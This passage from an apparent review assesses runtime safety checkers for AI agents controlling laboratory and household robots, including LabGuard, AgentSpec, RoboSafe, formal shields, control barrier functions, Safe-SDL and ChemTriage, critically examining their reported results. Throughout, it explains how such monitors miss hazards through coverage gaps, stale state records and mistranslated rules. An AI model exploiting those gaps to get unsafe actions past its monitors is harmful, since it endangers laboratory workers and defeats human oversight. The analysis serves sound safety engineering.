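The best system caught 41 unsafe scenarios after training on a random selection of examples from all four sources. When Yang and colleagues held back whole sources from training, the share of conditions that roughly matched the reference fell from 87.5% to 20.4%, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught fell surprisingly little, from 58.6% to 58.2%. They conclude that recognising when a rule applies matters most, since the ready-made checks and the registry supply much of the rest. That is plausible for chemical incompatibility, where the registry holds the important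 facts. But the scenarios may have been too clear-cut to reveal a wrong condition. If a translator turned a limit of 80 °C into 90 °C, the monitor would still catch a test scenario in which the robot heats something to 150 °C.

### What the fall in unsafe events measures

The summary of the LabGuard paper states that the system "reduces unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% after monitor compilation". This sounds like a robot without a guard compared with a robot that has one. In fact both figures come from guarded robots, and only the translator differs. The results below are for rules from unseen sources:

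| Translator | F1 for when a rule applies | Exact condition (%) | Unsafe events (% of episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 58.7 | 15.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 62.4 | 11.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untuned | 68.9 | 16.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 75.3 | 19.6 | 28.7 |
| Best system | 79.4 | 23.1 | 23.8 |

The fall of about 16 percentage points therefore measures the benefit of better translation. The baseline is an untuned small model, whose rules led to more unsafe events than simple text patterns did. Compared with the text patterns, the fall is about 10 percentage points. Even with the best system, almost a quarter of the episodes included an unsafe event.

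Yang and colleagues did compare guarded and unguarded robots in another experiment, in which a controller trained on demonstrations carried out 14 tasks in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. The guard intervened in at most 0.5% of the control steps. With the guard, the robot's success rate was slightly or moderately higher on every task, rising from 33.3% to 46.7% for heating a liquid, for example.

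This experiment provides much less evidence about safety. The safety layer itself counted between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per episode for the guarded robot. It cannot count hazards it does not recognise, so a checker with fewer rules could appear safer. The unguarded robot had no safety layer to count its violations, so the two robots cannot be compared directly.

For one pouring task, the team rescored recordings of both robots, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. This is a fairer test, but the scoring used the same compiled checks, so it would miss any violations they missed. Much of the improvement also did not require translated rules, since a filter with fixed limits on the arm's speed, joints and workspace alone reduced violations to 0.9. Every test was in simulation, and Yang and colleagues write that their results do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

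### The same problem in household robots

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) compares rules written by people with rules written by a model. It describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when a robot is about to pour, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it is not. Other possible responses to a broken rule are to ask a person, carry out a prescribed action, or have the language model reconsider.

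The team tested the rules on simulated household tasks. With hand-written rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Twelve of the rules handled 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule alone prevented 96.

Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules from ten safety guidelines and 25 example cases. They report a recall of 71%, so these rules missed nearly three in ten hazards. They also describe a figure of 95.56% both as precision and as the share of risky cases stopped, but the second description cannot be right if recall was 71%.

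The individual mistakes are more instructive than the scores. The model wrote a rule for a guideline about lighted candles that did not check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle. Another rule let the robot heat a kettle full of wine. The model also turned a vague guideline against pouring liquids with unsafe results into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise guidelines. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which covers translating policy documents, also warns that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. But making guidelines precise is a large part of specifying rules, so this advice gives some of the work back to people.

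A later test by a different team did not reproduce the perfect score of the hand-written rules. *RoboSafe* (2025) compares several safeguards on hazardous tasks from the same benchmark, using three robot agents based on GPT-4o. With AgentSpec's fixed rules, between 61% and 74% of the hazardous tasks still ran, compared with 83% to 86% with no safeguard. The rules interfered little with safe tasks, 91% of which succeeded. The team was promoting a rival method, and the two studies used different agents and may have used different rules. Still, one would expect few false alarms and many misses from rules that are correct but do not cover the new cases. The earlier 0% result should be credited to the particular rules and tasks tested, not to the rule language.

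RoboSafe tries to close the coverage gap by writing rules during the task. Before each action, a model that can interpret images examines the scene, retrieves similar cases and writes a short condition for a Python program to evaluate. Only 4.8% of the hazardous tasks ran to completion, and 89% of the safe tasks still succeeded. RoboSafe did less well on hazards that develop over several steps, such as a stove that someone has to turn off again. The robot made safe plans for 37% of these tasks, up from 10%. These tests were also simulated, apart from two demonstrations with a real robot arm.

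RoboSafe gives up the main advantages of a deterministic checker in return. The same action may get a different condition the next time, and nobody can review a condition before it takes effect. RoboSafe also stores conditions for later use if they run without errors, even though a mistaken condition can run without errors.

### Who can check a translated rule

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) guarantee that their monitor enforces the rules it receives, but they call the correctness of those rules "a separate authoring obligation". A translator may drop a clause from the source text, misstate a condition or add a rule that the text does not support. The researchers therefore check that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

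Programs can check rules for structural faults, such as a rule that can never apply because of the rules around it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports a test in which ordinary static checks, which examine rules without running them, found every planted fault. Language models that reviewed sets of 64 rules found the unreachable rule in only two or three sets out of ten. But structural checks are poor at detecting errors of meaning. Habib and colleagues cite a test in which 120 rules gave access to more data than the source sentence allowed, and structural checks caught only 11 of them.

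Habib and colleagues look for errors of meaning by translating each rule back into English and asking a language model whether the source sentence states it. On their own system's output, this check and a few simple tests flagged about 75 of 714 sentences (10.5%) for human review. These included 26 of the 31 actual errors, so five wrong rules still got through. Laboratory rules would probably need more review, because they involve physical conditions and not just permissions.

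The person who reviews the finished specification can also be wrong. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a formal specification would guarantee that a team of simulated robots won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer from three options 45% of the time. They tended to approve invalid specifications, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference.

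The task was harder than comparing one rule with one sentence. It resembles deciding whether a set of rules is enough to prevent an accident, which someone in a laboratory still has to do. *AuXSpec* (2026) found that even careful review misses errors. Of 14 mistakes in formal specifications for computer programs, human reviewers alone found nine, attempts at mathematical proof alone found two, and both methods found the other three. For the nine that only reviewers caught, the proof had succeeded but had proved the wrong statement.

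Reviewing a laboratory rule also takes more than one kind of knowledge. A chemist can judge whether two substances are dangerous together but may not know that one robot command counts as a "transfer" and another as a "pour". The robot's programmer knows the commands but may not know the chemistry. It therefore makes sense that Yang and colleagues used annotators from both fields, but most laboratories could not spare five reviewers for every rule.

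### When the equipment changes

A correct rule can stop working without anyone editing it. Suppose a laboratory with the bleach rule buys a machine whose command is labelled "dispense". LabGuard activates a monitor only if the action's label is in the rule's scope, which here contains only pouring, transferring and mixing. Until someone adds the new label or maps it to an old one, the machine can add acid to bleach without triggering the check or an error message. A new chemical can cause the same problem if its registry entry is incomplete, because the checker treats unlisted pairs as compatible.

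AgentSpec's pouring rule instead lists what is allowed. If someone buys a new houseplant and forgets to add it to the list, the robot won't water it. This is annoying, but the owner will notice and correct the list. With a list of prohibitions, an accident may be the first sign that the list is out of date. But a list of permissions is harder to maintain in a research laboratory, where new substances and combinations arrive all the time.

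### How much work translation saves

The published figures cover errors and flagged rules, not working hours, so they do not show whether automatic translation saves time overall. They do suggest that writing the rules is often a smaller job than it seems. AgentSpec covered 250 household hazards with 12 rules, and RABIT needed only 15. RABIT's trial user spent seven hours on setup, mostly describing the equipment and correcting the description, which automatic translation of safety manuals would not do. LabGuard likewise depends on people to program its checks and fill its registry.

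Automatic translation is more useful when there are many rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a safety policy of 88 rules for AI agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues' system translated more of the policy automatically, using a program to check the form of each rule and a language model to check its meaning.

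The resulting rules blocked between 94% and 100% of non-adversarial tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. Some of these blocks may have been correct, since the policy requires confirmation before every change and an agent that never asks for it breaks the policy each time. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules enforced, not how many of the blocked tasks should have gone ahead. They warn that developers may turn off the protection entirely if the rules are too strict. Comparing each rule with its source sentence would not reveal that the rules are too strict, because rules that are each faithful to the source can together make the work impossible. To find this problem, a laboratory has to run the complete rule base on plans it knows to be safe, as Yang and colleagues did with their 30 safe scenarios.

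## What shielding research can guarantee, and on what assumptions

Running a rule base on known plans shows how its rules work together on those plans, but an AI agent will keep writing plans that nobody has tried. RABIT and LabGuard check a new plan one command at a time, testing each command against the current laboratory state. A command can pass its test and still lead to a state in which every possible next command breaks a rule.

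Researchers in formal methods, the study of how to prove that a system behaves correctly, have a remedy called a shield, which allows only actions after which the system can still be kept safe. A program computes the shield from a formal safety requirement and a model of the system. Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize reward and will try dangerous actions if nothing stops it. But the theory doesn't depend on how the software chooses its actions, so in principle a shield could also guard against a language model's mistakes.

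### How an allowed action becomes a trap

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a 100-litre hot-water tank as its running example. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whatever the controller does. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

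Suppose the tank contains 97 litres and the controller asks to open the valve. After one second there will be at most 99 litres, so a check that looks one second ahead allows it. Now the controller is stuck. If the valve stays open, the tank may overflow, and if it closes, it breaks the three-second rule. The mistake was to open the valve at all, as the worst case for each starting level shows:

| Water when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
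|---|---|---|---|
| 93 litres | 95 | 97 | 99 |
| 94 litres | 96 | 98 | 100 (full) |
| 97 litres | 99 | 101 (overflow) | |

In whole litres, 93 is therefore the highest level at which the valve can safely open. The lowest level at which it can safely close is 4, which leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds. From 3 litres, the tank could run dry. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed has exactly these limits. It does not let the valve open above 93 litres, and when the tank is nearly empty, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

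### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

To compute a shield, a program needs the requirement in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "if". The most useful here are G, for "at every moment", X, for "at the next step", and F, for "at some point in the future". RABIT's rule that an arm may be inside a device only while the door is open would be:

G(arm inside → door open)

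The tank's requirement has four parts. Two of them keep the level within bounds, and the one below covers closing the valve:

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X closed) → (XX closed and XXX closed))

If the valve is open now and closed a second from now, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. The same rule applies with "open" and "closed" swapped.

All four are safety requirements in the technical sense, which means any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The hotplate is eventually switched off" is a liveness requirement. No finite record can prove that it has been violated, because somebody might still switch the hotplate off later. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes", turns it into a safety requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues' method covers only safety requirements.

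### From the requirement to the shield

Their method has five steps:

1. A program translates the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the observations and actions and moves to an error state if they violate the requirement. For the valve rule, the automaton has to keep track of how recently the valve switched.
2. The designers write an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. It must include everything the real environment can do. It may also include things that never happen, and it needs no probabilities.
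3. The program combines the two into a game. In each round, one player, who stands for the environment, picks any event that the model allows, and the other, who stands for the controller, picks an action. The controller loses if the game ever reaches the error state.
4. The program finds the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever.
5. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in W.

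The usual way to find W is to work backwards. The program starts with all the states that are not errors. It deletes every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller without a good reply, meaning that every action leads to an error or to a state already deleted. Then it repeats this until there is nothing more to delete. With s for the state, l for the latest observation and δ(s, l, a) for the state that follows action a, the shield is:

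allowed(s, l) = {a : δ(s, l, a) is in W}

The game for the tank has 602 states. One of the deleted states is "99 litres, valve opened a second ago", and removing it rules out opening the valve at 97 litres. The designers supplied four short formulas and the flow rates, and the computation derived the 93-litre limit from them. A person writing one-step rules for the same tank would have had to work out that limit by hand, which is easy here but gets much harder with several interacting devices.

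### Listing safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A shield can act before or after the software chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the software a list of safe actions, and the software picks one. A post-posed shield checks the software's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. To make a replacement less disruptive, the software can submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield substitutes a safe action of its own.

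Preemptive shielding suits a planner that picks device commands from a list. Post-posed shielding works even if the software cannot read such a list, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the software doesn't need to know about the shield. However, the command the shield substitutes only has to be safe. If a language model has written a script of 200 commands and the shield replaces the fortieth, the 160 after it may no longer make sense, and the experiment could be safe but produce nothing useful.

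Both kinds of shield have an advantage over RABIT's emergency stop, which may leave an arm in mid-air holding an open vial. Every state in the winning region has at least one safe action, so the shield can always select one. If stopping is dangerous in some state and the model includes that danger, the shield will select a different action.

### Experiments with simulated robots and games

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on five simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer:

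| Task | Requirement | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Avoid walls, and stay on a bomb for at most two steps | 2 s | No penalties for violations |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No penalties for violations |
| Car driving round a block | Avoid walls | 2 s | No crashes |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | Not given | No violations, similar scores |
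| Water tank | As above | Under 1 s | Learned the best behaviour sooner |

Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded software also usually learned faster, partly because it could learn from a blocked action without carrying it out.

The theorem rules out violations if the model is correct, and the model was exact in both grid tasks, so the absence of violations is unsurprising. The tests show that the programs work and that safety need not slow learning, but they do not show how hard it is to write a correct model of a real machine.

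### What the proof promises and what it assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system never violates the requirement and that the shield interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the software did next. A less strict shield would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that the designers had declared possible.

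These guarantees depend on four assumptions, and the model of the environment is the most demanding. If the tank's inlet pressure rises and 3 litres flow in each second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. In the game, the controller automatically wins if the environment does something the model rules out, such as this faster inflow, because the designers only promised safety in environments that fit the model. Once the shield registers such an event, every action counts as winning, so it stops blocking actions just when there is evidence that the model is wrong. A laboratory would need a separate rule for that case.

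The proof also assumes that the shield receives correct observations. If the level sensor sticks at 50 litres, the shield will let the valve open even when the tank is full. *RABIT* has the same weakness when a device misreports whether its door is open.

The requirement must also be complete. The tank's formulas do not cover temperature, so the shield would not stop the heater from boiling the water. This is the coverage gap found in LabGuard's tests, and a proof does not close it.

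Finally, a safe action must be available from the start. If someone switches the shield on when the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has just opened, the shield can no longer guarantee safety. Some chemical reactions also reach a point after which no command to the equipment will stop them. A shield can only help by preventing the earlier step, so its model has to include the reaction.

The guarantee therefore carries over best to the equipment that RABIT covers. Doors, grippers and valves have few states, and their behaviour is mostly known. Chemistry is much harder to model because a self-driving laboratory often mixes things to find out what they will do. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the main drawback of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) agree in their survey of the field, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime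 Enforcement in AI*, writing that if nothing is known about the environment, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

### Shields for imperfect models and noisy sensors

Several research groups have tried to weaken these assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaces certainty with a model that includes the probability of each event, and the shield blocks actions that are too likely to end in a violation. The researchers tested it on the game *Pac-Man* and on simulated service robots, and learning took far fewer attempts with the shield. This kind of shield is less restrictive because it does not have to block every action that has a remote chance of causing a violation. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and for a new reaction there may be no data to estimate them from.

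*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the need to know the probabilities in advance. The software learns them from experience, and the shield guards against every model that still fits the data. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence throughout, including while the software is learning. As data accumulate, fewer models fit and the shield becomes less restrictive.

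*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with models that turn out to be wrong. The designers write their assumptions about the environment as explicit formulas. If an observation contradicts one, the software repairs the formulas and continues with a new shield. This is better than allowing everything, and the method worked on the game *Seaquest* and a simulated mine pump. However, the shield can detect a false assumption only after the environment has violated it. Such a violation loses a few points in a game, but it could be the accident itself in a laboratory.

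*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that accounts for noisy sensor readings. It makes actions that are probably dangerous less likely, rather than sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This gives a weaker guarantee, since the software becomes safer but may still do something dangerous.

### Deadlines and handing back control

The tank example measures time in whole seconds, but a real device may respond at any moment. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, compute shields from timed automata, whose clocks run continuously. In their example, a light must stay on for between 1 and 5 time units after someone switches it on. The shield normally passes the controller's commands through unchanged. It takes over if a command comes at the wrong time, or if waiting longer would miss a deadline.

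Giving control back is more difficult. The shield has changed a command and cannot observe the controller's internal state, so it must infer that state. Bloem and colleagues give the shield a list of possible faults, such as a clock that reset when it shouldn't have. The shield discards the faults that don't fit the controller's later behaviour, and returns control when all the remaining ones imply the same state. Bloem and colleagues prove that this works for a single temporary fault on the list, if such a shield exists. Sometimes none does, and the number of faults to consider can grow exponentially.

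They tested shields without this recovery feature on a simulated line of cars, in which a learning program had to keep the cars close together behind a leader. A run ended early if two cars came within 5 metres of each other. The paper gives the number of runs as both 1,000 and 10,000, but only 1,000 fits its average running times:

| Cars | Crashes in 1,000 runs, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield during training too |
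|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

There were no crashes with the shield. But with four cars, where crashes were already rare, adding it cut the reward by 36%. The shield has to allow for the leader braking hard at any moment, so it keeps the cars further apart than is usually necessary. Even a shield that interferes as little as possible can therefore reduce the reward substantially. In every row, training with the shield gave lower rewards than adding it after training, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues found that shields tend to help learning. Bloem and colleagues say that more experiments are needed.

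### Computing the shield during the run

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of devices. Ten devices with two states each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have about a billion. A program that analyses every combination in advance soon becomes too slow.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, analyse only the near future. While a robot travels down a corridor, their program works out which situations the robot might face at the end and how risky each option there would be over a fixed number of further steps.

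They tested the method on a two-player version of *Snake*, a game in which each player steers a growing snake and must avoid collisions. In 200 trials, looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took over 10 seconds on average. Jansen and colleagues' method took about 6 hours to prepare a shield that looked 10 steps ahead in a similar game. With a 15-step shield, the learning program lost no games to collisions and won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% without the shield.

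The shield also uses a relative measure of risk. For each option t, the program calculates v(t), the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the steps it examines. It allows t if:

δ × v(t) ≤ the smallest v of any option

Here δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the safest option has a 1% risk, the shield allows options with a risk of up to 2%. Because the limit depends on the safest option's risk, at least one option is always available, which a fixed limit would not guarantee. But if the safest option has a 30% risk, the shield allows options with a risk of up to 60%. A laboratory would probably want the system to call someone long before the risk got that high.

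Looking a limited number of steps ahead reduces the original problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a trap may lie just beyond the last step. A 17-step shield would miss a slow reaction that overheats after an hour unless each step covers several minutes. The calculation time also has no upper limit. Könighofer and colleagues' survey recommends the method only where the system can safely wait for an answer. A robot arm holding a closed vial can usually wait, but a reaction that is heating up can't.

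### Requirements that change during the run

Laboratories change their rules and equipment too often to repeat a long computation each time. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that handle liveness and accept new requirements while the system is running. The method computes a template that marks each action in each state as forbidden, as one the software must eventually stop taking, or as part of a group from which the software must keep choosing.

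The shield then adjusts the probabilities with which the software picks its actions. It sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero. Each time the software uses an action that must eventually stop, the shield lowers that action's probability. If the software keeps passing up a required group of actions, the shield raises the probability of each action in the group by γ × n, where n is the number of missed opportunities and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. An operator can change γ at any time. For example, a robot's γ for visiting its charger could be small when its battery is full and large when it is nearly empty.

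When a new requirement arrives, the program merges the new requirement's template with the existing one. If a motor fails permanently, the program forbids the actions that need it and resolves any conflicts. The guarantee survives a change only if the system can still meet all the requirements together from its current state. For example, if a laboratory bans a solvent while a robot is holding an open flask of it, the robot is already breaking the new rule, and updating the shield cannot prevent that.

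Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 randomly generated grids, each up to 13 cells wide, in which a robot collected rewards and had to keep returning to a target area. A higher γ produced more visits and less reward, as intended. They also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander. They had no access to the closest competing programs, so they compared their shield only with a simple method of their own. They reported visits and rewards but not computing time, so their results don't show whether an update would be fast enough for a larger system.

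### Barrier functions for temperature and other continuous quantities

Temperature, pressure and position vary continuously, so unsafe states can't simply be deleted from a finite list. According to Könighofer and colleagues' survey, finding the least restrictive safe controller for such systems is undecidable in general, meaning no program can do it in every case. Practical methods use a stricter controller than necessary.

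One of these methods uses a control barrier function. *Safe-SDL*, the framework for laboratory safety whose limit for a hotplate appeared earlier, proposes it for self-driving laboratories. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the laboratory state x, and the system counts as safe as long as h(x) ≥ 0. For a reactor with a maximum temperature T_max, *Safe-SDL* uses:

h = T_max − T

A command is acceptable if h does not fall too fast for its current value:

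dh/dt ≥ −γh

For the reactor, this becomes dT/dt ≤ γ(T_max − T), so the permitted heating rate shrinks as the temperature approaches the limit. If the limit is 80 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by up to 4 °C per minute at 40 °C, by only 1 °C per minute at 70 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If this rule holds at every moment, the temperature can approach the limit but never cross it. LabGuard's filter, by contrast, keeps an arm's speed below a fixed limit regardless of the arm's position.

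If the AI requests a command u_AI that breaks the condition, the controller replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it:

u* = the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖²

A request to heat by 3 °C per minute at 70 °C would therefore be reduced to 1 °C per minute. A request that already meets the condition goes through unchanged. The same approach can keep a robot arm away from an obstacle, with h as the squared distance between them minus the square of the smallest safe distance. The arm can still move alongside the obstacle but has to slow down when heading towards it.

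The hard part is choosing an h for which an acceptable command always exists. Suppose a reaction would warm the vessel by 5 °C per minute without cooling, and full cooling can offset only 3 °C per minute of that. The temperature will then rise by at least 2 °C per minute whatever the controller does. At 70 °C the rule permits a rise of only 1 °C per minute, so no command satisfies it and the guarantee no longer holds.

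*Safe-SDL*'s example does not exclude this case. Its equation includes the heat from the reaction, but its h depends only on temperature. A vessel of warm water and a vessel full of unreacted chemicals at the same temperature therefore have the same h, although only the second may be about to run out of control. As with the water tank, being within the limit now does not mean that the system can stay there. A valid barrier function would have to account for how much heat the contents could still release, which may not be known for a new reaction.

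### What Safe-SDL proposes and what it has tested

The framework combines barrier functions with two other mechanisms. One is an operating domain, an idea borrowed from automated driving, which is the set of conditions in which the laboratory may run without supervision. Examples in *Safe-SDL* include keeping a vessel's pressure below 80% of its rated bursting pressure. *Safe-SDL* also defines a "safety envelope", the smaller region from which the laboratory is guaranteed to stay within the operating domain. This envelope is much the same as a winning region, but *Safe-SDL* gives no general procedure for computing it.

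The transaction protocol, called CRUTD, handles one operation at a time:

1. **Create:** the AI requests a change, and the system logs the request with its reasons.
2. **Read:** the system reads the sensors and locks the devices involved, so that no other process can use them.
3. **Undergo:** a digital twin simulates the whole operation, including the states along the way.
4. **Test:** the system compares the simulated states with the operating domain and the safe set.
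5. **Do:** the equipment carries out the operation, and the system aborts it if the sensors depart too far from the simulation.

The system then confirms the final state and releases the locks. After a failure, it stays in an aborted state until someone acknowledges the problem and finds the cause, which prevents an AI agent from just retrying. The protocol fills a gap that *Safe-SDL* acknowledges in barrier function theory. The theory assumes continuous measurement and control, but laboratory software sends separate commands and waits for them to finish.

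These are sensible proposals, and most resemble methods that work elsewhere, but there is little evidence that they work together in a laboratory. *Safe-SDL* cites the models' poor results on LabSafety Bench, which are a good reason to want a safeguard but not evidence that this one works. It also defines measures such as the false alarm rate and the delay before an intervention, but reports no values for them.

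The closest *Safe-SDL* comes to a test is an account of a chemical synthesis. An AI planner issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once, the digital twin predicts dangerous overheating, and the system rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst slowly, and the reaction stays within its limits. The paper calls this a "documented" intervention and credits UniLabOS, an existing operating system for automated laboratories. It doesn't identify the reaction, provide the measurements behind its temperature curves, or report what the barrier function did during the run, as distinct from the simulation beforehand.

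UniLabOS is also weak evidence for the framework as a whole. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that UniLabOS informed the framework's design, and elsewhere describes UniLabOS as lacking a unified safety theory. Finding some of the framework's ideas in a system that inspired it does not test the full set of ideas together.

*Safe-SDL* argues that its layers protect each other, so that a barrier function will catch a danger that the simulation misses. This is true of some faults, such as a software error in the planner. But the simulation and the barrier function both depend on an estimate of how much heat a reaction gives off, and on the same kinds of sensor. If the estimate is wrong, both can fail at once.

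*Safe-SDL* therefore does not test the mathematical guarantee on real chemistry, and it leaves results from working laboratories to future versions. The shielding experiments did not involve real chemistry either. They took place in games and simulations, and a simulated tank of hot water was the closest to a chemical reactor.

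## When the checker's facts about the laboratory are missing or wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if its observations are correct, and simpler checkers also depend on correct facts. LabGuard's monitors compare each proposed action with a stored record of every registered container, including its contents, volume, temperature and capacity. Suppose somebody rinses a beaker with bleach and puts it back without updating the record, which still lists the beaker as empty. If the robot's next proposed action is to pour acid into that beaker, the rule against mixing acid and bleach is not triggered. The program then approves a dangerous action, even though the rule is right and the program has applied it correctly to the record.

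One wrong fact can also affect many later verdicts. The software that Yang and colleagues describe updates the record after each approved action, so if the robot then fails to deliver a liquid, the record lists liquid that isn't there. *Safe-SDL* calls this kind of mismatch "state drift."

People enter some of the facts by hand, as RABIT's trial user did when typing in the position of every device. *LabEvolver* (2026) contrasts hand-entered layouts with its own system, which builds the starting record from the images of a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour, and updates the record as the experiment proceeds. This saves typing and could reveal that someone has moved a beaker, but if the software misidentifies an object, the record will contain a wrong fact.

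Wrong facts are hard to detect because they look just like correct ones. Missing facts are easier to detect, at least in principle, because a program can check whether a value is absent, but it then needs a sensible way to respond.

### A third verdict

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemTriage*, give an example in which one number decides whether a plan can go ahead. The plan transfers exactly 120.5 mL of a reagent solution, and the synthesis needs 0.058 mol of the reagent. The amount delivered is the volume times the concentration:

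| Recorded concentration | Amount delivered | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 mol/L | 0.058 mol | Approve |
| 0.20 mol/L | 0.024 mol, or 42% of the target | Reject |
| None | Unknown | Escalate |

Escalating means asking a person for the missing fact. A checker that can only approve or reject has to treat a solution of unknown concentration as either safe or unsafe. Approving the plan could let a hazard through, while rejecting it may make an AI agent rewrite a plan that was fine, when someone only needed to measure the concentration. If a plan has both a missing fact and a confirmed conflict, the checker should reject it, because no further information will resolve the conflict.

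The team built 102 test cases from 34 publications, three from each. The three cases shared a synthesis plan and differed in only one laboratory record. In one case that record supported the plan, in another it left out a necessary fact, and in the third it contradicted the plan. Chemists reviewed every case and its correct verdict.

Three workflows reviewed the cases using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. In the simplest workflow, Sol, the strongest model, read the whole case and gave a verdict. ChemConsensus divided the work among specialist agents for subjects such as toxicology, fire safety and equipment. In ChemTriage, a cheaper model called Terra listed the plan's requirements and marked each one as established, unresolved or contradicted, citing the relevant records. If a requirement stated outright in the case failed, the review ended. Otherwise, Sol reviewed the case independently, and the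 program kept the stricter finding on most other requirements.

Language models made the chemical judgements in all three workflows. ChemTriage's program only checks that the list is complete and cites valid records, then applies a fixed rule that rejects the plan if any requirement is contradicted, escalates it if any is unresolved, and otherwise approves it. The results therefore show how well models interpret laboratory records, but give little evidence of how well a rule base would perform. The verdicts are also not deterministic. When the team submitted 64 cases three times each in a follow-up test, 7 received different verdicts.

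### How well the models used it

| | Sound plans approved | Missing facts escalated | Conflicts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 15.6% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 59.8% |
| ChemConsensus | 51.7% | 14.3% | 75.9% | 47.3% |
| ChemTriage | 38.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 71.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first three columns, so a program that escalated everything would score 33.3%. Some reviews ended without a verdict, so it is fairer to compare two systems only on the cases both completed. On the 96 cases completed by both ChemTriage and the single model, ChemTriage scored 70.8% and the single model 59.4%. On the 84 cases completed by both ChemTriage and ChemConsensus, ChemTriage scored 73.1% and ChemConsensus 45.9%.

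ChemTriage's advantage over the single model is mostly that it holds up fewer sound plans. On the shared cases, it approved 12 of 32 sound plans, compared with 5 for the single model, though it still held up about 62% of them. It also approved 6 of the 64 plans that it should have stopped, compared with 4 for the single model. That difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that ChemTriage is better at preventing dangerous runs. The single model hardly distinguished sound plans from those with a missing fact, escalating 81% of the former and 85% of the latter.

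One of ChemTriage's errors was approving the transfer of the solution with no recorded concentration. Terra failed to complete its review, so the case went straight to Sol, which filled in the list of requirements and approved the transfer. Sol had escalated the same case when it was the only model reviewing it. ChemTriage also approved a case in which the records confirmed that the laboratory had a suitable pressure vessel but not that the vessel could run at the required settings.

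The models can do the arithmetic. When asked about one quantity at a time, they spotted all 16 missing values and judged 94% to 98% of the quantities correctly. They have difficulty recognising which missing fact matters among many records. Stating in the record that the value was missing helped somewhat. Wrong approvals fell from 5 of 24 to 2 when Sol worked alone with the list of requirements, and from 4 to 3 with a variant of ChemTriage. An ordinary program would detect a field marked "unknown" every time, but only if someone had already decided that the plan needed that field.

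Real laboratory records may be harder to review than these. A language model helped draft these records, and a simple program could predict the correct verdict in 92 of the 102 cases from the wording of the altered record alone. The reviewing models had no training on these cases, so it is unclear how much the wording helped them.

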